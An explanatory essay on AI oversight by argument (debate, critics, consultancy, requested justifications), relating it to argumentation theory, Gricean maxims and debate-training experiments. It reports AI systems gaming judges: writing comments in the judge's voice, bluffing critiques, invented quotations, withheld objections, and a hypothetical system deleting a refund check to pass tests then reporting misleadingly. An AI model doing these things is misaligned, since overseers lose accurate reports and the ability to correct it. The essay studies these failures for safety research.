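# Does oversight through argument presuppose that AI systems share human discussion norms?

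## Oversight by argument and the norms of discussion

Oversight by argument is a family of methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, accepts, rejects or rewards a system's output based on arguments, justifications or explanations. The system may argue against a rival system, face a critic, or explain itself when the judge asks. The methods are for work that the judge cannot check directly because it is too long, technical or hard.

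People settle many questions by weighing arguments. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses hears both doctors out, and a jury listens to two lawyers. When this works, it is partly because people mostly follow discussion norms, the rules that participants in a reasonable discussion expect of one another. They mean what they say, answer the question, stand by their claims and give way when somebody refutes them. We can't assume that an AI system does any of this. Whether oversight by argument presupposes that it does depends on the norm and on what we mean by "presuppose", which has three quite different senses.

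### Why judge an argument instead of an answer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders the tasks one might give an AI system by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but anyone can recognise success. Someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it landed one. For harder tasks still, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because its flaws may be too subtle to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but that criticism may itself be mistaken, and so may the reply to it. The paper proposes debate, in which this exchange continues until it reaches a point the person can judge.

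Their analogy is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is a good one. But she can have a second copy of the program reply and let the two copies play to the end of the game, when she only has to count the score.

A mathematical example shows how much argument can reduce the judge's work. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>60</sup>, roughly a billion billion. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about sixty rounds they disagree about a single number. By testing whether that number is prime and doing some addition and subtraction, the judge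 can catch a false claim about a total she could not have computed.

This depends on Bob knowing where the falsehood is and on the question splitting cleanly into halves. Most questions people care about do not split this way, and Irving and colleagues offer their mathematical cases only as analogies.

### The main forms

Debate, in the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, runs as follows.

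1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything that bears on the choice (beaches, prices, February weather). This keeps the debate short enough for a person to read.

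Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong. The judge can question the system before deciding whether to accept the answer. Nobody argues the other side, so any objection has to come from the judge.

In the answer-and-critic setup, one model produces the work and a second model, the critic, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides. This is roughly a debate that stops after the first objection. It saves time, but if the critic invents a fault, there may be nobody to point that out.

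Requesting a justification requires only one AI system. The system gives an answer, the judge asks why, the system gives reasons, and the judge accepts the answer, rejects it or asks again. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a simple version of this.

Many models write out text while they work towards an answer, and overseers can read this reasoning trace for signs of error or bad intent. Unlike in other forms of oversight, the system has not addressed this text to the judge as an argument, at least not to begin with. ICAR's *Roles*, an entry in a French research laboratory's online dictionary of argumentation, sets out linguists' distinction between the people a speaker addresses, overhearers, who hear the words by accident, and eavesdroppers, who listen on purpose. Overseers who read a reasoning trace are eavesdroppers, but they become its audience if they start rewarding or punishing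 the system for what they read there.

In all five forms, the judge can use the verdict once, to decide whether to act on a particular answer, or the developers can use it as a training reward, which makes the system more likely to produce whatever won. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training. They write that once training is over, it is enough for the system to state its answer, without a debate. Because human time is expensive, they also suggest training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

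A judge's mistake does more harm when her verdicts serve as training rewards. A reviewer who falls for a slick but empty argument has accepted one bad answer, but if her verdict is a training reward, the system also learns to make such arguments again. Winning approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

### An ideal discussion: four stages and ten rules

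A list of discussion norms makes it easier to ask which of them oversight needs. The most detailed list comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam. Its central model is the critical discussion, an idealised exchange whose only purpose is to settle a difference of opinion on its merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides this discussion into four stages. In the confrontation stage, the difference of opinion comes into the open. In the opening stage, the parties establish their starting points. *Argumentation and communicative practices* (van Eemeren and Andone) also places in this stage the division of roles between a protagonist, who defends the standpoint, and an antagonist, who doubts it. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist defends the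 standpoint against those doubts. In the concluding stage, the parties work out together whether the defence has succeeded.

Ten rules govern the whole discussion, and under the theory, breaking any of them is a fallacy. The table states each rule in plain words. In the examples, Anna thinks the town should close Mill Street to cars, and Ben doubts it.

| Rule | What it asks | A violation |
|---|---|---|
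| 1. Freedom | Do not stop anyone from putting forward or questioning a standpoint. | Anna: "You drive, so you don't get a say." |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint if the other party asks you to. | Anna: "Take it from me, it will work." |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only what the other party has actually put forward. | Ben argues against banning cars from the entire town. |
| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it. | Anna talks about her twenty years on the council. |
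| 5. Unexpressed premise | Do not invent unstated assumptions for others or disown your own. | Anna promises quieter nights, then denies assuming that the traffic will go elsewhere. |
| 6. Starting point | Do not pretend that something is common ground, or deny that it is. | Ben: "As we both accept, the shops will lose trade." |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning that you spell out in full must be logically valid. | Anna: "All dangerous streets are busy. Mill Street is busy. So it is dangerous." |
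| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable type of argument, and use it correctly. | Anna cites a famous heart surgeon on traffic flow. |
| 9. Concluding | Drop a standpoint whose defence has failed, and drop doubts that the defence has answered. | Anna has met every objection Ben accepts as relevant, and he goes on doubting. |
| 10. Language use | Do not be unclear or ambiguous, and do not wilfully misread others. | Anna won't say whether "closed" means on Sundays or for good. |

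From 1996 to 2008, the Amsterdam group tested whether these rules reflect ordinary people's judgments or only the preferences of one school of theorists. Participants read short dialogues and rated one contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Van Eemeren and Garssen report that direct threats averaged 1.86, against 5.41 for comparable moves that broke no rule. Of the 24 kinds of fallacy tested, only the "you do it yourself" reply scored above the neutral 4, at 4.45. Replications used respondents from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. The tests covered only four of the ten rules (freedom, obligation to defend, argument scheme and concluding) and used deliberately clear-cut cases. Still, ordinary people seem to hold something close to the norm for those four.

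Respondents were worse at spotting a disguised violation of discussion norms than an open one. When the researchers presented a threat as friendly advice, or a personal attack as a reply to somebody posing as an expert, respondents found it less unreasonable.

### Grice's maxims

None of the ten rules requires a speaker to believe what he says. That requirement appears in the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who was interested in how people understand one another when they leave so much of what they mean unsaid. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and gets the reply, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't literally answer the question, but any competent speaker gathers from it that the milk has run out and that more is on its way.

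Grice's explanation is that hearers assume speakers follow a cooperative principle, meaning that they say what suits the accepted purpose of the conversation at that stage. He spells out the principle in four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
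- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief.

The maxims can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker who knows only part of an answer may have to choose between saying less than the hearer wants and saying more than the evidence supports.

An overseer who relies on Grice's maxims infers more than an AI system literally says. If the system reports that "all the tests in the payments folder pass", a cooperative reader concludes that no important test has failed anywhere else, although the system has not said so. If the system knows that an important test is failing in another folder, its report is true but the reader's conclusion is false. Grice wrote of speakers who break a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously". Zenker, van Laar and colleagues (2023), in *Norms of Public Argumentation and the Ideals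 of Correctness and Participation*, note that such breaches can deceive the hearer and normally damage the speaker's credibility if discovered.

Pragma-dialectics includes a version of this. Alongside the ten rules for settling a disagreement, van Eemeren and Grootendorst adopted rules of communication that combine Grice's maxims with the philosopher John Searle's account of speech acts (promising, asserting, asking and so on). As van Eemeren and Andone list them, a speaker should not perform speech acts that are incomprehensible, insincere, superfluous, pointless or out of place. Sincerity is therefore part of the ideal, as a condition on communicating at all. An observer can mostly tell from a transcript whether somebody has kept the ten rules, but cannot tell from it whether they were sincere.

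### A debate has three parties

In a critical discussion, the people who disagree also decide the outcome, but in an AI debate a judge decides it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2005), in *Theoretical Construction and Argumentative Reality*, describe the same change in court cases, which they class as adjudication and in which the parties try to convince the adjudicator rather than each other. The first two columns below follow their comparison, and the last adds the debate protocol.

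| Stage | Critical discussion | Court case | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | The parties have a difference of opinion, and the decision is theirs. | A third party has the power to decide the dispute. | The protocol gives both systems a question, and each states an answer. |
| Opening | The parties share rules and starting points, often without saying so. | Written law supplies most of the rules. | The designers set the turn limit and the judge's instructions. |
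| Argumentation | Each side answers the other's criticism. | Each side interprets facts and evidence for the judge. | Each side makes statements for the judge. |
| Concluding | The parties decide jointly, or go back to where they started. | The judge gives a reasoned decision, with no going back. | The judge picks a winner. |

The concluding stage changes most. In *Judging Debates*, an essay on student debating competitions, Schut remarks that one group argues and another draws the conclusion. The debaters need never agree, so the concluding rule no longer binds them. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, a debater who switches to a better argument halfway through has admitted defeat and loses. If Alice says "Wait, no, Hawaii!" after Bob has answered her on Alaska, Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best destination of the three. They grant that this is unnatural in a human discussion,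 where both sides learn as they go. ICAR's *Rules* reprints a set of rules from 1838 in which the American logician Levi Hedge wrote that the professed object of controversy is "truth, and not victory". Debate has the AI systems try to win, in the hope that arguing for the truth is the easiest way to do so.

So a debate is not a critical discussion as it stands, but it may still be reasonable. In 1993 Eveline Feteris, a theorist of legal argument, asked whether the same is true of Dutch civil procedure. The parties to a lawsuit can't be expected to cooperate, since the defendant is usually there against his will and either side may stall. They therefore fall short of the higher-order conditions, the attitudes and circumstances that a critical discussion takes for granted. Feteris answers that the judge compensates by doing alone what discussants would do jointly. He sets time limits, allots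 the burden of proof, decides which facts count as common ground and rules on whether the claim stands. The law also requires him to justify his decision, and the losing party can appeal. Feteris argues that, by the theory's own standards, a decision reached this way is no less reasonable than one the parties reach by themselves.

That is encouraging for oversight by argument, up to a point. Besides keeping order, Feteris's judge acts as an extra antagonist, who checks the legal basis of a claim even if the defendant never appears to contest it. He can do this because he knows the law at least as well as the parties and has a written code to test their arguments against. The judge of an AI system usually has neither advantage, and she relies on arguments because she can't assess the matter herself.

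Some forms of oversight lack this triangular shape. An answer with a critic has it, but consultancy and requested justification involve only two parties, the AI system and the judge. The judge plays the antagonist and then decides whether her own doubts have been met. Her decision does not depend on the AI system's agreement.

### Three things that "presuppose" can mean

Suppose an AI system has rewritten part of a shop's payment software in a 6,000-line patch. The reviewer is a competent programmer, but she has only one afternoon, so she will not read most of it. The system tells her that the patch fixes a bug that charged some customers twice and changes nothing else. While skimming the patch, she sees that it deletes a check on the size of refunds, and she asks why. The system replies that another part of the program already performs that check.

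The relevant norm is Grice's maxim of quality, which says that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or have no evidence for. Her review can presuppose that norm in three ways.

A reviewer may need the AI system to hold the norm of asserting only what it has grounds for. If she has no time to check another part of the program, she takes the system's word about it on the assumption that the system follows this norm. If that assumption is wrong, nothing else in her review will catch the error. Holding a norm here means having a settled disposition to follow it, even when breaking it would benefit the system and nobody would notice. This definition leaves open whether an AI system has beliefs in the full human sense.

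Or she may need the system only to behave as if it held the norm, because incentives make it do so. The company could bring in a second system that gains, at the first one's expense, whenever it exposes a false statement by the first. Even a system with no regard for truth would then have a reason to tell the truth about the refund check, provided it expects its rival to detect a false statement and be able to show the reviewer that it is false. The idea is that competition enforces honesty, and similar incentives act on people. Two candidates in an election debate may care only about the audience, yet van Eemeren and Andone observe that if they want anyone to take their discussion seriously, they must act reasonably "or maintain at least the appearance" of doing so. Such incentives work only to the extent that the audience or the rival can tell the appearance from the real thing.

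The last possibility is that only the reviewer applies the norm. She gives the system's word no weight. She asks for the exact line where the other check takes place, opens the file, and tries to push through a refund larger than the original payment. If the refund goes through, she rejects the patch. This test works the same way whether the system is honest, careless or hostile. She does what Feteris's judge does with an uncooperative defendant. This is the safest of the three arrangements but also the most wasteful, since she will reject sound patches, maybe many, that she cannot confirm in an afternoon.

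Within the same review, the reviewer can enforce some norms herself but not others. If the system ignores her question about the deleted check, she can see that, and she can enforce the obligation to defend by refusing any change that comes without an answer. The norm of quantity is harder to enforce. If she hadn't noticed the deletion, she wouldn't have known to ask about it, and no rule she applies to the text in front of her will reveal what the system left out. For that she needs either a system that volunteers the information or a rival with a motive to tell her.

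It also matters whether her verdict is a one-off or a training reward. Incentives shape a system through consequences, and a single review of a finished system may have none that it responds to. Debate in its original design fits neither case neatly. During training, an opponent can expose any false claim, but afterwards the system may answer with no opponent present. If it cannot tell whether a debate will follow, it may well go on answering as though one might. If it can tell that none will, its users are relying on whatever disposition the training left behind, so they again need a system that holds the norm.

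## Whether competition can replace shared norms

The reviewer with the 6,000-line patch would have an easier job if telling the truth were the winning strategy. The strongest case for doing without shared norms is that a contest can be designed to make following the norms the way to win, so that both sides need only want to win.

### Why lying might lose

Irving and colleagues rest debate on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose they are right, and one debater, Alice, gives a false answer. Her opponent, Bob, can win by refuting her, which is easier than defending the lie, so he does and she loses. Bob runs the same risk if he invents an objection to a true answer, because Alice can refute it. Each debater then does best by telling the truth, given that the other is trying to win. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player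 can gain by changing strategy alone.

The prize gives Alice a reason to behave as several discussion norms require. If she leaves an objection unanswered, the judge may take it as sound, so she answers it. If she wanders off the subject, she wastes one of her few turns. She can admit that she doesn't know something, but Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this only if she also wins the argument that her ignorance is justified, because otherwise "I don't know" would be a safe reply to everything.

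The debate game does not require either AI system to defend a falsehood. Unlike barristers, who argue for the side that hires them, both systems may give the same answer if they think it is the best one. Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from, and two systems that are rewarded together could settle on a consistent but false story.

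"AI Safety via Debate" reports a toy experiment in which two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Without this rule, it won only 74.4% of the time. In this game, the rule replaced the norm that speakers stand by their claims, so neither program had to hold that norm.

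The programs could not lie about a pixel, though, and the classifier had no opinions they could flatter. Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in any given setting. They worry, among other things, that if the judge already believes Alice's false statement when the debate begins, Bob may lose even with an excellent refutation.

### Rules of argument among people who only want to win

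Economists had been deriving rules of argument from self-interest for decades. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in her decision. They can withhold facts but cannot forge them, so her best defence is to assume that whatever they withhold is unfavourable to them. If a used-car buyer reasons this way, the owner of the best car shows its service record so that the buyer won't mistake it for a worse one. The owner of the next-best car then has the same reason to show hers, and so on. If the buyer is too trusting to reason this way, competition between informed parties with opposed interests can still reveal what she needs to know.

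Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), asked what rules a listener should adopt if she has time for only a few arguments and both debaters only want to win. In their model, the best rules make the force of a counterargument depend on the argument it answers, because the listener can learn from a debater's choice of reply. If he answers a point about Alaska's weather with one about Bali's restaurants, she can suspect that he had nothing good to say about the weather. A norm much like relevance therefore arises from the listener's limited time and doesn't require goodwill from the debaters.

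The rule against forgery matters a great deal in both models. It suits a debate in which the judge can check every quotation against the source, but it suits one about the payment patch less well, because an AI system can report a test that it never ran.

A debate can also mislead the judge when every statement in it is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, models debates in which each side reveals true facts one at a time to a judge who revises her estimate after each. If the answer depends on only a few facts, a short debate can reveal them all. If it depends on more facts than the debate has time to cover, the debater with the worse answer can select true facts that mislead the judge, confuse her, or stall until the turns run out.

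### What the theorems prove, and about which judge

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that reads a statement and declares it true or false in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class called P. If an AI system supplies solutions for H to check, the reach grows to the class NP. Now let Alice make a statement *x* about a question *q*, and let Bob reply with *y*. Alice wins if

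∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is something she can say that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE. This contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the work would take exponentially long. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is one example.

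The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge is right about the final statement. The judge cannot be biased or tired, because the theorem defines truth by the judge's verdicts.

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power hides the possibility that an honest debater might need to do more work to win than any real system could. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, the honest side wins with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however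 long the work is.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as partly random. In their example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear flaws. Alice, one of the two debaters, drops a study and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call it flawed. In this version the honest side wins at least three debates in five, and repeating the debate improves those odds. The debate needs few human judgments only if small shifts in human opinion do not change the final answer much.

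The results also depend on three further assumptions, which are that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument step by step, that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments are right apart from some random variation. If raters consistently mistake large studies for sound ones, an honest debater in this model is one who correctly predicts that mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can hold when the judge is wrong about some kinds of question.

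Some newer work tries to write standards of good argument into the rules of debate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either disputes one of them or shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few small errors would overturn it. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and she lists 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 are false claims, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If she lists only 50, a single false claim may be enough to make her wrong about the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him win instead by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such an error.

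The process repeats on whichever claim Bob picks, until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance. The full tree of claims would have 99 × 99 × 99 endpoints, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues show that honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. This is a stronger result than an equilibrium, where honesty is best only against an opponent who also plays well. The drawback is that Alice also loses when her claim is true but her only argument for it is fragile.

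They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, putting questions to it without assuming anything about how it works. To do substantially better, designers would have to assume something about how people judge. In the existing proofs, human judgment always gives the right answer.

Rewarding debaters for the verdict does not stop them from shaping the judge's beliefs about matters outside the question, even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different honest arguments can win the same debate. A debater can therefore choose among them for reasons of its own, deciding which true claims to present and how to order and frame them.

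A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one based on debate for an AI system that does research in a computing centre with no outside connection, where a few bad actions could not cause a disaster. According to the sketch, anyone relying on debate would need people who mostly judge the final small claims correctly, since random mistakes average out over training but shared biases do not. The protocol must stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly find. Small changes in the judgments behind an answer must not change the answer. Training must also continue while the system is in use, so that its behaviour does not drift.

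The remaining item on the list is that an AI system might avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might know what is wrong with Alice's answer but not say so. UK AISI calls for "exploration guarantees", evidence that a system is not passing up rewards in this way, and says that nobody yet knows how to get them. So the competitive scheme still depends on the debaters' dispositions, because they have to want to beat each other even if they don't care about the truth.

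### When honesty pays

A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much depends on the judge. Alice gives an answer, and a critic attacks it whether or not it is true. If the answer is false, the critic finds the flaw with probability *f*, and the judge then recognises it with probability *r*. If the answer is true, the judge accepts the critic's spurious objection with probability *s*.

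A false answer fails only if the critic finds the flaw (probability *f*) and the judge then recognises it (probability *r*), so it survives with probability 1 − *fr*. A true answer survives with probability 1 − *s*. Honesty is the better strategy only if true answers survive more often, which requires *fr* to be greater than *s*.

| Case | *f* | *r* | *s* | True answers survive | False answers survive |
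|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable critic, fairly good judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% | 28% |
| Judge misses most real flaws | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 73% |
| Critic bluffs well | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Critic bluffs very well | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 28% |

Training responds to the difference between the last two columns. A system trained on the verdicts of the judge in the second row would learn to give false answers, even though the critic is as good as before. The judge in the third row rejects most true answers, but training on her verdicts would still favor honesty because she accepts false answers even less often.

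This crude model leaves out the critic who misses the real flaw but wins by bluffing. If such a bluff also works with probability *s*, the condition weakens to *r* > *s*: the judge must recognise real flaws more often than she falls for invented ones. Either way, the theorems in effect set *r* to 1 and *s* to 0 and are about finding rules that make *f* high. For real models, researchers have to measure all three by experiment. On *f*, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate without training helps only when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

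### Models trained to win

Training can change all three numbers, because a critic rewarded for winning may get better at both finding flaws and bluffing. The first clear success was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), in which a small language model argued about short stories that the judge could see only in quoted excerpts. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training it to argue without an opponent, as a consultant, brought no such improvement. The researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer.

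In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them only for answers that a judge model accepted. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Late in training, the strongest judge in the main experiment accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less. The experiment had no critic, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped.

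Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the training reward. The researchers had one Gemini model play both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who wrote a short critique of her solution. A weaker Gemini model, the judge, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the debaters never trained on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

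Kenton and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, Alice faced the judge without a critic. In the other, she was rewarded for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when rewarded for correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results. The gain of about two percentage points is small, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate how certain it is.

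Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because on a task with no answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after the peak while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, her accuracy held steady and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the right answers for much longer.

In the transcripts, when Alice had no opponent, she fooled the judge by writing comments into her solutions in the voice of the judge or of Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of her answers contained such comments. She also declared problems flawed and relied on authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice no longer showed these habits, except that she sometimes declared a problem flawed. She also still took shortcuts.

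To test whether incentives could overcome bad intentions, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction: "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training she ignored it and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. This also happened without a critic, but her accuracy lasted better with one. This result is the best evidence so far that incentives can stand in for a norm, since a system told to break the norm ended up following it. However, an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and the team did not test goals instilled by earlier training.

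The same pressure made good instructions ineffective. Bob's usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but later he hardly ever conceded and behaved just like a Bob whose prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also picked at the wording of the problems. His reward rose only when hers fell, so he never gained anything by agreeing with her.

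Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer and write that he may lie "and this would still be considered the correct operation of the debate ...". As in the original design, only Alice's first answer matters after training. On this view, oversight requires only that Alice behave as if she held the norm of sincerity, and neither debater has to actually hold it. That is coherent for training, but it means the reviewer of the payment patch shouldn't expect an honest second opinion from a critic trained this way.

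They also admit that Bob's tactics are less impressive than a good lawyer's. He used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early trials, critiques had no length limit and the judge favoured long ones, so Bob's grew until he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. In the calculation above, *s* had caught up with *fr*. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. At 150 words he grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held.

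The cap forces debaters to be brief, as Grice's maxim of quantity requires. Competition alone had not made them brief, because long-winded arguments were winning. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic with a real but subtle objection may have to leave out the part that would have persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the debaters in some way like this.

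They compare their result with concurrent work in which a critic kept exploiting the judge. That team also trained models on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Yet the solutions kept getting more accurate, and with the weaker judge they ended up better than those from models trained without a critic. This resembles the third row of the table, where true answers usually lose but false ones lose more often.

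The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and they suspect that the other team had to hold its model back because the model could already solve most of the problems. The other team's published curves also come from a single training run. Still, both critics learned to bluff, and the main difference is how much damage the bluffing did. A developer who wants only good answers might tolerate a judge who is often wrong, but a developer who also plans to act on the verdicts can't.

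Giving Alice the last word helps when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could answer him, her accuracy came close to what it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal. Her replies fell short of reasonable discussion, with capital letters and accusations against Bob, but they seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

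A rebuttal has little effect if the judge doesn't respond to it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the right verdict, whether by attacking Alice or supporting her. Bob improved only slowly. He learned to tell good solutions from bad reasonably well when that was his only task, so the problem lay elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too erratic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

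Researchers haven't settled how much of the benefit comes from competition and how much from criticism of any kind. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any models. To imitate the effect of training, they sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the ones that did best with the judge. When the judge had no critic, choosing solutions for their appeal to the judge lowered accuracy on programming tasks. Adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques, as a critic trying to win would, made no detectable difference. The study covered only 28 problems, and the group says it cannot rule out a small effect.

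Kenton and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, or did worse. They also found that judge hacking came sooner when two solutions competed without argument and the judge picked the better one than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

The disagreement bears on whether oversight can work without norms. If a critic has to train against Alice to be useful, developers must accept one that bluffs and rely on word limits and rebuttals to limit the bluffing. If a fixed critic works as well, they could choose one that already tends to be honest, and no further training would give it an incentive to become dishonest.

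## Sincerity in arguments, explanations and reasoning traces

A critic that bluffs does not mean what it says, and whether this matters to an overseer depends on what she wants to learn from it. When the reviewer of the payment patch asked why the system had deleted the check on refunds, it replied that another part of the program already performs that check. If she opens the file and finds that this is true, she knows that the deletion is safe, but not why the system made it. Perhaps the check was making a test fail, deleting it was the quickest way to pass, and the system found the other check only when she asked. The system's reason makes no difference to the safety of this patch, but it matters for later ones, because a system that deletes whatever makes a test fail will eventually delete a check that has no duplicate.

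A reviewer who asks "why?" may be asking for a reason to accept the deletion or for a report of what caused it. She can check a reason whatever the system's motives for offering it. A report of causes helps her only if it is accurate, and she can't confirm that by opening a file.

### Arguing for what you do not believe

In pragma-dialectics, sincerity is part of arguing. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst require a person who argues to believe that her standpoint and premises are acceptable and that the premises justify the standpoint. If she doesn't, they class her argument as an attempt at manipulation. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, reply that insincere arguing is still arguing. They borrow the point from Searle, who noted that an insincere promise is still a promise. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still committed himself to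 repaying it. Similarly, a person who argues takes responsibility for believing her premises and conclusion, whether or not she does. She argues sincerely if her beliefs match these commitments.

Arguing from a claim one has no opinion about also counts as insincere on this account. In one example, a student wants his friend to spend the day on a theorem he hasn't studied yet, so he tells her that the exam will presumably be set by a professor who is fond of it. He has no idea who will set the exam, so he argues insincerely even if his guess turns out to be right.

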